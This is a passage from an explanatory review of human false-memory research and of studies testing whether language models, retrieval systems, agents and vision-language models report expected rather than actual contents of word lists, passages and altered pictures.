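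Psychologists disagree about how much of the illusion comes from people's standards of evidence. Miller and Wolford (1999) argued that most of it does, because people demand less evidence before accepting a word that fits the theme. Wixted and Stretch (2000) replied that the same results would appear if people applied one standard to every word but found words that fit the theme more familiar.

Lenient standards matter less when a test makes people choose between two words. If "sleep" appears beside "bed", a person can't accept both and has to pick the one they remember better. Cooper and colleagues found that this format substantially reduced false recognition but did not eliminate it, so leniency probably explains only part of the illusion.

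Warnings work best when people can also study the material again. In *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm* (Watson, McDermott and Balota, 2004), young and old adults studied and recalled the same 60 words five times. Young adults who were warned beforehand had almost stopped recalling the lures (related words that were not on the list) by the second attempt. Older adults who were warned made fewer errors on the first attempt, but did not improve over the next four. Both activation-monitoring theory and fuzzy-trace theory can explain this, because repeated study gives people more details to check their memories against, and older adults tend to be worse at such checking.

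### Distinctive details

Israel and Schacter (1997), in *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, gave people more detail to remember. Everyone heard lists of related words. Half of them saw each word written on a screen as they heard it, and the others saw a line drawing of it. In the second of two experiments, with 18 people in each group, the drawings almost halved false recognition of the lures:

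| Type of item | Judged old after seeing words | Judged old after seeing drawings |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 79% | 78% |
| Critical lure | 66% | 35% |
| Lure from a list that the person had not studied | 28% | 8% |

In the first experiment, the drawings reduced false recognition of lures and other closely related words from 47% to 17%.

Greater caution explains part of the change. People who had seen drawings also accepted far fewer words from lists they had never studied. Israel and Schacter subtracted these errors to measure how much studying a related list increased acceptance of its lure. With drawings, that increase fell from 20 to 13 percentage points in the first experiment and from 38 to 27 in the second, but neither fall was statistically significant. People who saw drawings were still more likely to accept a lure if they had studied its related list.

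But caution alone would also have led people to accept fewer of the words that were on the lists, and they accepted just as many. After seeing drawings, they were 43 points more likely to accept a studied word than a lure, compared with 13 points after seeing words. The drawings seem to have given them better memories, which let them set a stricter standard without losing correct answers.

Israel and Schacter suggest that people reasoned from what they could not remember. Someone who has seen a drawing for every word can answer "new" when they don't remember a drawing of the word being tested. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999), in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, called this the *distinctiveness heuristic* and found that drawings helped older adults too. People reason similarly when they say they didn't see a doll in a kitchen because they think they would have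 noticed it.

The drawings may also have kept people from thinking as much about what the words had in common. Gingerich and Dodson, in *Why distinctive information reduces false memories*, found evidence for both this explanation and the distinctiveness heuristic. Smith and Hunt (2019), in *When do pictures reduce false memory?*, noticed a possible flaw in the original drawings, which people did not always name as Israel and Schacter intended. A drawing that brings a different word to mind could make the theme of the list less obvious.

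All three theories can explain why distinctive details help. In fuzzy-trace theory, the drawings add verbatim detail. In activation-monitoring theory, they make it easier to check where a memory came from. In the Bayesian formula, they lower the noise variance, so the trace gets more weight and the prior less. The remaining illusion is easiest to explain as activation or gist, since it depended on having studied the related words.

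Like drawings, judging each word separately can make items distinctive. In *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words*, people made these judgements as they studied the words, and received a warning before the test. The illusion was smaller than usual, but still clear.

### Asking where a memory came from

With word lists, asking people about the source of each memory often isn't enough to prevent false memories, though it should help if people are confusing what they heard with what they thought. Coane and colleagues note that people confidently attribute lures (related words that were never on the list) to a particular source, for example when asked which of two speakers said the word. The person answering can only consult the same mistaken memory, and may add a false detail to it.

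Asking about sources has worked better when people had another explanation for their memory. In *Rich false memories can be reversed*, Oeberst and colleagues interviewed people three times about events from their past, including some that had not happened. By the third interview, they had false memories of 27% of the invented events after mild suggestion and 56% after strong suggestion. The researchers then explained that a memory can come from other sources, such as a family story or a photograph, and that repeated questioning can create false memories. The rate of false memories fell back to its level in the first interview.

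These results support the idea that people can correct errors by thinking about where their memories came from, but they may not carry over to memories of an office or a word list. Oeberst and colleagues could point to a specific outside influence. Someone who remembers books that weren't in an office has no interviewer or family story to suspect, and their own knowledge of offices is a less obvious explanation.

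### Freedom not to answer

Many memory tests require an answer to every question. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) compared such tests with ones that let people withhold answers. When people could withhold answers, their reports were more accurate but usually contained less. In one experiment with a strong incentive for accuracy, a quarter of the participants made no errors in the answers they chose to give.

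Koriat and Goldsmith propose that people judge how likely each answer is to be right and give it only if their confidence is above some threshold. A greater penalty for mistakes raises the threshold. But withholding doubtful answers improves accuracy only if people have more doubt about their wrong answers than their right ones.

Critical lures often don't meet this condition, because people are sure they heard many of them. Koriat and colleagues reviewed 108 word-list studies in which people could leave words out. On average, people still recalled the lure after 34% of the lists.

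Even so, 89% of the words they reported had been on the lists. Both figures can be true because each list has many words and only one critical lure. Someone who recalls half of a 15-word list reports seven or eight correct words, and a one-in-three chance of adding the lure makes little difference to the total. The studies therefore don't show that a typical statement from memory is as likely to be false as true, but they can leave readers with that impression. When Koriat and colleagues asked 38 psychology students who had just read about these experiments, 84% thought a recalled word was about equally likely to be a lure or a word from the list.

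High overall accuracy doesn't help much if the one false item is the important one. Koriat and colleagues give the example of a witness who describes a crime accurately but adds a weapon because the rest of the scene suggested one. People who are free to leave things out omit many doubtful details, but a witness who clearly remembers seeing a weapon would probably still report it.

Outside the laboratory, people can also make an uncertain answer less specific, for example by saying "late afternoon" instead of "four o'clock", or "fruit" instead of "apple". Koriat and colleagues report that people do this when they doubt the more precise answer, and that it makes their answers more accurate. The word-list experiments don't allow this. "Several words about sleep" would be right, but participants have to write the words themselves.

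## Word lists and altered passages given to language models

A word list is already text, so researchers can give Roediger and McDermott's experiment to a language model almost unchanged. When the list is still in the model's context, the model rarely accepts the critical lure, a related word missing from the list, as one of the listed words.

### Models that can still read the list

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models released in 2024. The first message of each conversation contained 12 word lists. Each of the next 168 messages gave one word, and the model had to answer "Z" if it had been on a list and "M" if it had not. The researchers used 30 versions of the prompt because small changes in wording or layout can alter a model's answers. In an earlier study with the same lists, people wrongly said that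 70% of the lures had been on a list.

| Model | Lures accepted | Other absent words accepted | Listed words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The larger model in each family accepted almost no lures. Qwen2 7B accepted nearly a third of them, but it accepted other absent words just as often, so the theme of the list does not explain its errors. Only the smaller Gemma and Llama models showed anything like the human illusion, and it was much weaker.

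Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave 120 words from eight lists to a version of GPT-4 and then tested it on 48 words. It recognised every listed word in the test, and accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other absent words. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4's errors as similar to human false memories. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller. GPT-4 accepted lures about six percentage points more often than other absent words, while hearing the related list raised acceptance of lures by 56 points among Roediger and McDermott's students.

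The difference is likely because the model can consult the exact words, while a person who heard the list has only a memory of it. Most language models keep separate vectors for every token they have read and use a process called *attention* to draw on them while producing an answer. When a question mentions "sleep", the model can check whether the same word appears earlier in the conversation. In one condition, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 do arithmetic before the test, as Roediger and McDermott had done with their students. The list was still in the conversation, and GPT-4 still recognised every listed word.

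These experiments therefore resemble testing a person who can look at the list while answering, so they are a poor way to compare human and machine memory. They are still useful for judging how well a model can check a short document for a particular word.

A language model can still make errors when it has the exact text. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 invented facts that each placed an object in a location. They varied how many facts mentioned the same object or location, from 1 to 20. As this number rose, the model accepted more false pairings of objects and locations it had seen separately, but it still recognised nearly all the true ones. Global matching models of human memory predict this pattern, because a false pairing of frequently mentioned parts resembles many stored facts.

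Models may also recognise the experiment. In pilot runs for *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing words of the classic lists. A model that knows the trick can avoid it, as could the student who noticed what Roediger and McDermott's lists had in common. Zou therefore built new lists from data on which words people associate, and the model still accepted no lures.

### Removing the exact words

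*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether access to the exact words protects models from the illusion. Hybrid models store what they have read in an attention cache, which holds separate entries for each token, and in a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. After each model read a list, the researchers deleted one of the two stores and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had been in the list.

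| Model | Lures accepted with both stores | With attention cache only | With recurrent state only | Unrelated absent words accepted with recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% | 89% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 5% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 60% | 99% | 18% |

With only the summary, the models accepted many lures but far fewer unrelated words. They also accepted "sunlight" after reading a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". They never succeeded when asked to look up a particular entry in a short dictionary. The recurrent state seems to preserve the theme and parts of the words but not a usable record of which words appeared, much like the gist trace in fuzzy-trace theory.

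Some of the errors may also occur because models were never trained with a store deleted. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 56% of unrelated words with only its attention cache, so its 60% for lures mostly reflects a tendency to say yes. In a smaller test, Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures whichever store was deleted. But the two Qwen models in the table and Falcon-H1-3B support the explanation well, because they made few errors with the exact record and many without it.

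### Searching stored notes by meaning

Many AI systems keep documents or notes outside the model and search them by meaning. An *embedding model* converts each text into a vector, so texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, applied this method to 24 published word lists. They converted the words and lures into vectors with the embedding model BGE-large, and counted a test word as "recognised" if its similarity to the list was above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, where the system accepted no unrelated words. At that threshold it accepted 14 of the 24 lures (0.583), which the paper compares with a human rate of about 0.55.

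The match is close only when the system's rate is compared with the 55% for recall in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. The system's task was closer to their recognition test, in which the students accepted 72% to 81% of the lures. With only 24 lures, a different answer on one would also change the system's rate by about four points.

The rate also depends on the threshold and the embedding model. *The Price of Meaning* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, compared each test word with the average vector of its list. BGE-large again accepted 0.583 of the lures, at a threshold of 0.864. A system using MiniLM, a smaller embedding model, accepted 0.208, or 5 out of 24. BGE-large also accepted lures much more often than unrelated words, and this result is firmer because it held across a wide range of thresholds.

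Barman and colleagues also prove that changing the threshold can't always solve the problem. Suppose a system gives each word a score *s* by multiplying its vector by a fixed query vector (an inner product). If the lure's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of the listed words, its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

$$s(\text{lure})=\sum_i a_i\,s(x_i)\ \geq\ \min_i s(x_i)$$

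Here the $x_i$ are the listed words, and the weights $a_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so any threshold that accepts every listed word also accepts the lure. If three listed words score 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 and the lure is their equally weighted average, the lure scores 0.87. A threshold of 0.88 would reject the lure, but also two of the listed words.

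A lure whose vector is only close to such an average can score slightly lower. The system will still accept it if every listed word clears the threshold by more than this shortfall. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures were close enough to an average for the result to apply. Since the system rejected ten lures, it must also have rejected, or only just accepted, some of the words on those lures' lists.

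The proof doesn't cover systems that also check the exact text. In the follow-up, a keyword search accepted no lures, and neither did Qwen2.5-7B with the list in its context. But keyword search misses notes that express the same idea in different words, and it agreed with the search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. A system can instead search by meaning to find relevant notes and then check their wording.

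Accepting a lure in this experiment probably doesn't count as a memory report. A search for "sleep" returns stored entries such as "bed" and "rest" with their similarity scores, but not "sleep" itself or any statement about what the list contained. The researchers turned the score into a "yes" by applying a threshold. A developer who used the score the same way would create a false report, for example by marking a log as containing a failed login because it had an entry with a similar enough meaning. A language model that reads the returned entries could distinguish a similar entry from an actual match.

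### Agents that work from their own notes

AI agents often work through more material than they can keep in context, so they write notes or summaries and rely on those later. Whether they can still check for an exact word depends on what the notes preserve.

Zou's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Each night it rewrote its notes from that day's transcript. It took the word-list test on the eleventh day and again after another night, when only the notes remained, and accepted no lures either time. Zou's explanation is that the agent can't read back a word it never wrote down. The notes seem to have kept lists almost word for word, since the agent recalled 93% to 100% of a separate ordered list. The test would be harder, and closer to the situation of a person who remembers the gist, if the agent had written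 only "a list of words about sleep."

The agent did much worse when the transcripts contained plausible errors. Before the nightly rewrite, Zou altered 40% of the messages by changing or adding details, or by substituting earlier messages from the same speaker. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 76% to 60%. When Zou instead corrupted the same share of messages with text from *Moby-Dick*, the average score stayed at 76%. Zou examined the notes from one run of each kind and found 112 warnings about corrupted content in the *Moby-Dick* run and one in the run with plausible errors.

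For some questions, the transcripts contained the answer in several places and Zou had altered only some of them, so a correct copy remained. The agent still answered only 40% of these questions correctly after plausible alterations, compared with 75% when the transcripts were intact.

Zou planted these errors, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent adds expected details to its own notes. It does suggest that an agent may not notice such a detail once it is in the notes. A later report could match the notes and still misdescribe what happened.

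*eMEM* (2026) adapts the word-list test to robots and other agents that store descriptions of places. The agent must say whether each of five objects was in a room, when four were there and the fifth is a similar object that was not. An agent that has stored a counter, sink, fridge and kettle might wrongly confirm a microwave, much as Brewer and Treyens's visitors recalled books that were not there.

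### Passages that contradict well-known facts

A word list may suggest "sleep", but a model has no firm prior belief that the word is on the list. Researchers can create a stronger conflict by editing a passage to contradict a fact the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a *context-memory conflict*, to distinguish it from contradictions between two passages or within the model's knowledge.

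Early studies reached very different results. Longpre et al. (2021) replaced the name that answered a question with another, and models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie et al. (2024) instead supplied fluent passages that supported a false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one name swapped may still contain details that fit the original answer, while a newly written passage can be consistent throughout. The amount of text also matters. When Chen et al. (2022) gave models 50 to 100 passages, fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory.

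*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong the passages were, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Models often replaced their own correct answer with the false one in the passage. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they were less confident in their original answer.

These results fit the Bayesian account fairly well, but models don't always give the passage more weight where they should. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were less persuasive about facts that tend to change or attract dispute. A fact's tendency to do so predicted persuasion better than how well known it was. For a fact that changes over time, such as who holds an office, a recent document is often more reliable than what a model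 learned in training, so the model should give the document more weight.

Newer models can also follow a passage too readily. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 study by Sun et al. in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge. When the prompt included a highly plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge, its accuracy fell to 33.7%. So a model that answers from memory instead of a document in one setting doesn't necessarily do so in general.

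As with the five-legged dog, it matters whether a question is about the world or about the input. If a passage names the wrong author of a famous novel, a model may be right to distrust it when asked who wrote the novel, but not when asked who the passage says wrote it. Many conflict experiments ask about the world and count the passage's answer as correct. Longpre's 47% is therefore not an estimate of how often models misreport a document when asked what it says.

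A model can also fail on an altered passage because the passage is hard to follow, rather than because the model relies on memory. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by replacing familiar names, dates, numbers and other details in documents while keeping the structure, question and reasoning steps the same. If a model does worse on the altered version, harder reasoning is unlikely to be the cause.

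### Familiar riddles with a detail changed

Altered riddles test whether a model answers the question it was given or a familiar one that resembles it. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone changes the riddle to say that the surgeon is the boy's father, that answer contradicts the text.

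*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles with questions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the imitations, and every model did worse on the imitations. The models reasoned more literally about the imitations but often still looked for a clever answer. In these cases, they were misled by an expectation about the kind of question rather than by a remembered fact.

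Memorised answers probably account for some of the gap. The researchers gave models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest, and some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that reproduced more riddles also answered more of them correctly (rank correlation 0.88). The 84.9% may therefore overstate how well the models reason about riddles, and the drop to 50.7% may overstate how much accuracy they lose by expecting a trick.

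An altered riddle also needs a single defensible answer, or a model that finds another valid reading will seem wrong. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), researchers reworded the final questions of altered puzzles to narrow the possible answers, for example to a choice between two options. They then read the models' responses for loopholes and unexpected but valid interpretations, and checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers was also correct.

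## Altered pictures shown to vision-language models

Altered photographs test whether a model reports what is in a picture, as altered passages do for text. Some of these tests closely resemble Brewer and Treyens's experiment with an office that had no books, except that the model still has the picture when it answers, while the visitors answered from memory.

### Missing objects and missing parts

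Li et al. (2023) showed models ordinary photographs and asked whether particular objects were in them. The researchers chose some of the absent objects at random and others because they often appear with something in the photograph, as a fork often appears with a knife. Models wrongly answered "yes" more often about the second group than the first. Ye-Bin et al. (2024) instead deleted common objects from photographs. According to Vo and colleagues, models often said the deleted object was still there.

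Vision-language models also tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, so a "yes" about a deleted fork may not reflect an expectation. Li et al. could account for this tendency because they asked about random objects as well as likely ones, and it would affect both equally. Word-list experiments make the same comparison when they test lures alongside unrelated words.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. They generated 554 pairs of realistic pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows it with a different number, such as a gecko with one leg or a giraffe with five heads. Sixteen models chose from four possible numbers.

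The models gave the usual number about 64% to 67% of the time when the edit had removed parts, and 22% to 36% of the time when it had added parts. A model that gives a three-legged cat four legs is reporting a leg that isn't in the picture, which is the closest these experiments come to recalling the books. Accuracy was low even when the right answer was zero or one, where counting is not hard. People who saw the same pictures almost always gave the number shown, rather than assuming that a missing leg was hidden behind another.

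### Seven kinds of altered picture

Vo and colleagues tested a wider range of images, mostly with a single element added or removed. The 1,392 images include photo-like pictures of animals and logos, which they made with AI image generators and checked by hand, and diagrams they drew with code. The animals are 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in 2025. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." To check that the models could recognize the subjects, they first showed them 66 unaltered images. All five models identified every subject and gave every usual count correctly. For the optical illusions, this check covered the name of each illusion and its well-known answer. The grids had no familiar original to check.

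The table gives averages for the five models. An "expected" answer is the one that would be right for the ordinary version or, in a grid, would fit the surrounding cells.

| Pictures | What the researchers changed | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added a leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered stripes, circles, points or curves | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9.25% | 88.92% |
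| Chess and Chinese chess | Removed or replaced a piece in the starting position | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | Added or removed a row or column | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Reversed the true answer | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Grids of shapes or tally marks | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The models were right about 1.01% of the altered birds and 2.50% of the altered mammals. Nearly all of the correct answers came from GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right.

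The overall average of 17% slightly overstates the models' accuracy on altered pictures. The row for optical illusions combines original and altered versions, and its questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%, and using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%.

The researchers invented the grids, unlike the other pictures, so the models could not have learned their pattern in training. The number of shapes in each cell rises steadily towards the centre, but one cell breaks this pattern. When the models miscounted the shapes in that cell, 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern around it. The picture itself had created the expectation, much as a list of words about sleep creates one.

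Repeating the questions didn't help much. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each question five times, and the models gave their most common answer about 93% of the time. At least one of the five answers was right for only 27% of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 91%. Neither consistency nor stated confidence would have helped a user spot a wrong answer.

The researchers also placed the ordinary and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The five models correctly answered "no" for only 12% of the pairs. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because a model with a habit of answering "yes" would do just as badly. A further set of questions, such as whether a five-legged puma is "an animal with 4 legs", is weaker evidence for the same reason. The models answered 25% of these correctly. Some of them are also debatable,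 because a shoe logo with a fourth stripe is still recognisably an Adidas logo, and a person might say so.

### Expected answers and miscounts

A model that counts badly should make varied mistakes. Shown a five-legged dog, it might answer four, six or three, and it should also miscount some ordinary dogs. The models Vo and colleagues tested made no mistakes on the ordinary versions, and fewer than 4% of their answers about the altered animals were wrong numbers other than the usual one. The researchers report how often models wrongly give the usual number, as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that counts carelessly from one that relies on learned facts about dogs.

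The measure is less conclusive when an edit adds only one item. A model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog will also answer "four", without using any knowledge of dogs. Correct answers on ordinary dogs are evidence against this explanation, but an added leg could be unusually easy to overlook. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise the earlier pictures for this problem and for including large counts. Many of their own edits are bigger, such as a car with six wheels, so a model that missed one wheel would answer "five" rather than the usual "four".

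When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual number. Across the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, 49.5% of answers were correct, 39.1% were the usual number and 11.4% were some other number. The usual number made up 77% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. When the models were given no options, the usual number still made up about 74% of errors.

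These models are also weak at counting itself. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a test called BabyVision in which the best model scored 20.5% at counting blocks in three-dimensional piles, while people scored 100%. The piles had no familiar number of blocks that could have misled the models. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't fall as the numbers rose, presumably because a model can answer "eight" for a spider's legs without counting them.

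Weak counting probably also makes the models rely more on their prior expectations, as Bayes' rule would suggest. A high share of expected answers shows that the models relied on an expectation, but not whether they could have counted the items without it. Even without it, they might well have miscounted the lines on a Go board, which normally has 19 each way, or the pieces on a chessboard with 31, though it's much harder to believe that they can't count the legs of a three-legged bird.

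Vo and colleagues compared the effects of poor counting and familiar animals by asking a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to distinguish four from five. It was right 66% of the time with plain rectangles and 50% with animal legs, where guessing would score 50% in both cases. It answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals, even though its image encoder had captured enough information to distinguish them from four-legged ones.

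The strength of the expectation also seems to matter. Models in *CounterCount* gave the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other bugs, but only 9% of altered buildings. Insects almost always have six legs, while a cottage can have one chimney or three. As with the lengths of pears, the prior should have less weight when a category varies more. But thin legs are also harder to see than chimneys, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

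### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues suspected that the rest of the picture was leading the models to give the expected answer. They cropped the animals to their legs, cut logos out of their surroundings, and used code to remove or change the familiar setting of the diagrams. They then asked the same counting questions.

| | Original altered pictures | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
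| Correct | 17.05% | 38.14% |
| Expected but wrong | 75.70% | 35.12% |
| Other errors | 7.25% | 26.74% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points, with gains of 12 to 26 points for each model. Wrong answers that matched the expectation fell by almost 41 points, but only about half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became other mistakes. When the models could no longer get an answer from the familiar setting, they often miscounted, which is further evidence that the expectation had been hiding weak counting.

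Cropping also makes a picture simpler, which may account for some of the gain. Alzahrani and colleagues tried a more limited change, blurring everything except the parts to be counted and keeping those parts in the same place and at the same size. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, and the share of expected wrong answers fell by 4.8. The blurring may have been too weak to hide the subject, since a model can still recognise a bird from a leg or feather. The effect of recognising the subject probably lies between the two results, if results from different pictures and models can be compared at all.

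When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average. Naming the subject in the question lowered the average accuracy of two models by 4.8 points, mostly because they did much worse on chess and Chinese chess. The questions used by Alzahrani and colleagues already named the subject. Replacing words such as "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference, apparently because a model that recognises a parrot in the picture doesn't need to read the word.

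### Longer reasoning

Some models write out reasoning before they answer and set its length themselves. Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by the length of this reasoning. Accuracy rose with length to about 40%, then fell as the reasoning grew longer. The expected wrong answers kept getting rarer, so the fall came from an increase in other mistakes.

o3 wrote no reasoning at all for 36% of the questions. Vo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in what the model already knows, and the later decline to overthinking. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't control how long the models reasoned. A model may write more because a picture is hard to count, in which case the difficulty of the picture would cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. The longest groups also contain few answers, as few as 1 for o3 and 13 for o4-mini.

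Alzahrani and colleagues ran a better test of whether reasoning itself helps by asking four models the same questions with reasoning switched off and then on. Reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, much less than the rise to 40% might suggest.

o4-mini behaved differently when it could crop and enlarge images. Its accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent. However, Vo and colleagues found that it used these tools for only about 30% of questions, and its overall score rose by just two points, from 23% to 25%. Even when it did use them on the altered animals, it counted only 8% correctly.

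### Are the pictures too strange?

Nearly all dogs have four legs, so a five-legged dog may look like a flawed picture of an ordinary one. AI image generators can also leave faint distortions that confuse a model. However, Alzahrani and colleagues generated the ordinary and altered pictures in each pair with the same system, and the models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary ones, so generated pictures were not a problem in themselves.

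Vo and colleagues found that models did not consistently do better on pictures made by a system from the same company. For logos made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the expected wrong answer 89% of the time, compared with 97% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also failed on diagrams drawn by code.

Some models can detect the extra legs. Moondream-2B, a very small model that counts by marking the position of each item, counted correctly for 74% of the altered animals. The larger Molmo-72B reached 90% when it marked positions in the same way. Their developers had trained them to do this, so these results don't suggest that a general model could do as well without that training.

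Image size made little difference either. Average accuracy rose from 15% for the smallest images to 18% for the largest. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.8-27B counted the five-legged wolf's legs correctly once it received a finer version of the image. Enlarging a picture doesn't always give a model finer detail, and different models process images differently. Lack of detail may explain particular failures but not the low average accuracy.

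As with the office without books, these error rates don't apply to ordinary pictures. They matter most to someone who asks a model to inspect products for defects or find what is missing from a scene.

### Would people miss the change too?

People do make the same mistake if they see the picture very briefly. Vo and colleagues showed 78 participants ordinary and altered animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Each person read the question beforehand and had unlimited time to answer. These were the results for the altered animals:

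| Viewing time | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

When people saw a picture for only 0.2 seconds, about two thirds of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. They relied on the usual number less when they looked for longer, as the Bayesian account predicts when evidence improves. Even at 0.2 seconds, they were far more accurate than the five models, which averaged 2%. Each group had only 16 to 28 people, but the differences are too large for the small group sizes to matter much.

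In *CounterCount*, people scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These figures overstate how well one unsuspecting person would do, because they are based on the majority answer of 25 people. Those people also had good reason to look for oddities, since they had first passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered.

Alzahrani and colleagues therefore warned the models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what they could see. This instruction also made clear that the question was about the picture, not the animal. The models' average rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, while people who received the same warning scored 97.8%. Most of the gap between people and models therefore does not come from misunderstanding the question or lacking a warning.

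### Models tested in 2026

The newest models in *CounterCount* were released in 2026 and include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Someone choosing among these models by their scores on ordinary pictures would therefore pick one that gets more than half of the altered ones wrong. The best scores on altered pictures were 64.6%, by Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, and 62.1%, by Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.6 Luna scored below both.

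These scores are much higher than the 17% average for the 2025 models, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the tests differ. *CounterCount* offers four options, so guessing alone would score 25%, and its changes to the pictures are often larger. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 30.72% on the original test. The best of the first five models, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. More than half of that gain came from chess and Chinese chess, where GPT-5 scored 85%. It counted fewer than 5% of the altered animals correctly.

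Sun and colleagues obtained similar results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a set of pictures that also included clothing, everyday products, brain scans and objects with missing parts. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Both models also made many mistakes on the ordinary pictures, so not every error on the altered ones came from a prior expectation.

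It's unclear whether larger models do better. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open-weight models gave the expected answer instead of the correct one more often, and suggested that knowing more makes a model more prone to this error. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally made it less often, except in the Gemma 3 family.

*Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The model correctly counted the items in four home-made drawings, including a six-legged cat. This is weak evidence that prior expectations no longer distort its counts. The cat was a simple diagram with "Count carefully!" written below it, and the shoe with two stripes carried no brand name. A chessboard with five pieces on it gives little reason to expect any particular number.

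Models released as recently as mid-2026 still gave the expected number for many altered pictures in which people can easily count the actual number. It is less certain how much better the strongest models do with reasoning and image tools, because Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four models they tested with reasoning on were all open-weight.

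## Questions about images and files that were never supplied

When a model says that a five-legged dog in a picture has four legs, it may be following its prior, or it may have failed to make out the fifth leg. A *missing-input test* rules out poor vision by asking about a picture, file or tool result that the model never received. Any contents the model describes must then come from its training or from the wording of the question.

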